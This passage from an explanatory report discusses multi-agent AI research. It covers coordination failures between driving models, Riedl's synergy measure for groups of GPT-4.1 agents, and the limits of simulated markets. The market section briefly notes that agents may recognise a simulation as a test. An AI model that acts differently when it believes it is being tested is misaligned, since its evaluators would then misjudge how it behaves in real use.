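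In another of their experiments, the models lacked information about the other driver's habits. They trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. Although each model followed its own rule correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The extra training itself might have caused some of the failures, so a pair trained on the same rule would be a better comparison.

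### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Agents in a group may act side by side without coordinating. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers who credit a team's success to the whole being greater than the sum of its parts should test that claim. It discusses a method from Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025).

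Riedl's groups play a guessing game. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum rises by 50 and may overshoot, so a group of identical agents can alternate between too high and too low indefinitely. The group does better if some agents make large changes and others keep their numbers the same.

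The method measures how much two agents' current guesses reveal about what both will guess next, and divides that information into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the current guesses and T is the pair of next guesses. Uᵢ is the information about T available only from Xᵢ, Uⱼ is the information available only from Xⱼ, R (redundancy) is the information available from either, and S (synergy) is the information available only from the two combined. An example of pure synergy is a lamp that lights if two people toss fair coins and the results differ. Someone who sees both coins can work out whether the lamp is lit, but seeing just one leaves the odds at 50%.

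Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compares each result with shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks any alignment between agents.

In the main experiment, 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents played under each of three conditions. The control groups got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, the agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

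Synergy was above the shuffled level in all three conditions, including the control, so synergy alone doesn't show useful teamwork. The current guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only in the third condition, which suggests that the agents' behaviour had become aligned with the goal. Even there, the guesses of three agents gave no more information than those of the most informative pair. Success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different roles.

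Preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents also suggest that copies of one model interfere with each other. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 percent, perhaps because randomness made the copies behave less alike.

The method isn't ready to assess a particular team. A related test, which predicts the group's total error, gave results significant at the 5 percent level for only about 3.5 percent of groups, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. The strong overall result comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl also used only one game and didn't try to show that a group beats a single agent, and a single agent could easily find the number by halving the range. Evidence of coordination doesn't replace a comparison with one agent on the same budget.

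### Simulated markets and real ones

Researchers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed, which they can't do with a historical event. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Researchers can't rerun that day without the algorithms to measure how much they contributed.

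Reruns also reveal failures that don't happen every time. If a market breaks down in one run out of five, a single run will miss the problem 80 percent of the time, while 30 runs will almost never miss it. Adding agents or deals to the same market can't replace reruns, because they all affect one another, so for this purpose Project Deal's 186 deals count as one observation of a market.

The weakness of simulations is their lack of realism. In Magentic Marketplace, a customer gets no value from a purchase that lacks even one amenity they wanted, and businesses have no reputations to lose. Agents may also recognise a simulated market as a test. Hammond and colleagues describe a trade-off between making a simulation faithful and keeping it simple enough to analyse. Since large populations of the most advanced models would cost too much, they suggest training smaller models to stand in for them.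 This substitution needs checking, because the choice of model can change the result. When Vallinder and Hughes had successive generations of agents play a cooperation game, Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent.

A simulation is therefore better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it will. Anthropic's two trials are more realistic because they started with real people and goods and then reran the trading. But the people said what they wanted only once, so the reruns can't show how people would change their prices or instructions after a bad deal.

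The operator of a real market can also experiment. Suppose it wants customers' agents to wait for three offers before buying, to counter their bias towards the first. It could test the rule in a simulation for unwanted effects, then introduce it in randomly chosen cities and compare prices and complaints there with those in other cities. If agents trade between cities, the comparison will be less accurate, because the rule will also affect cities without it.
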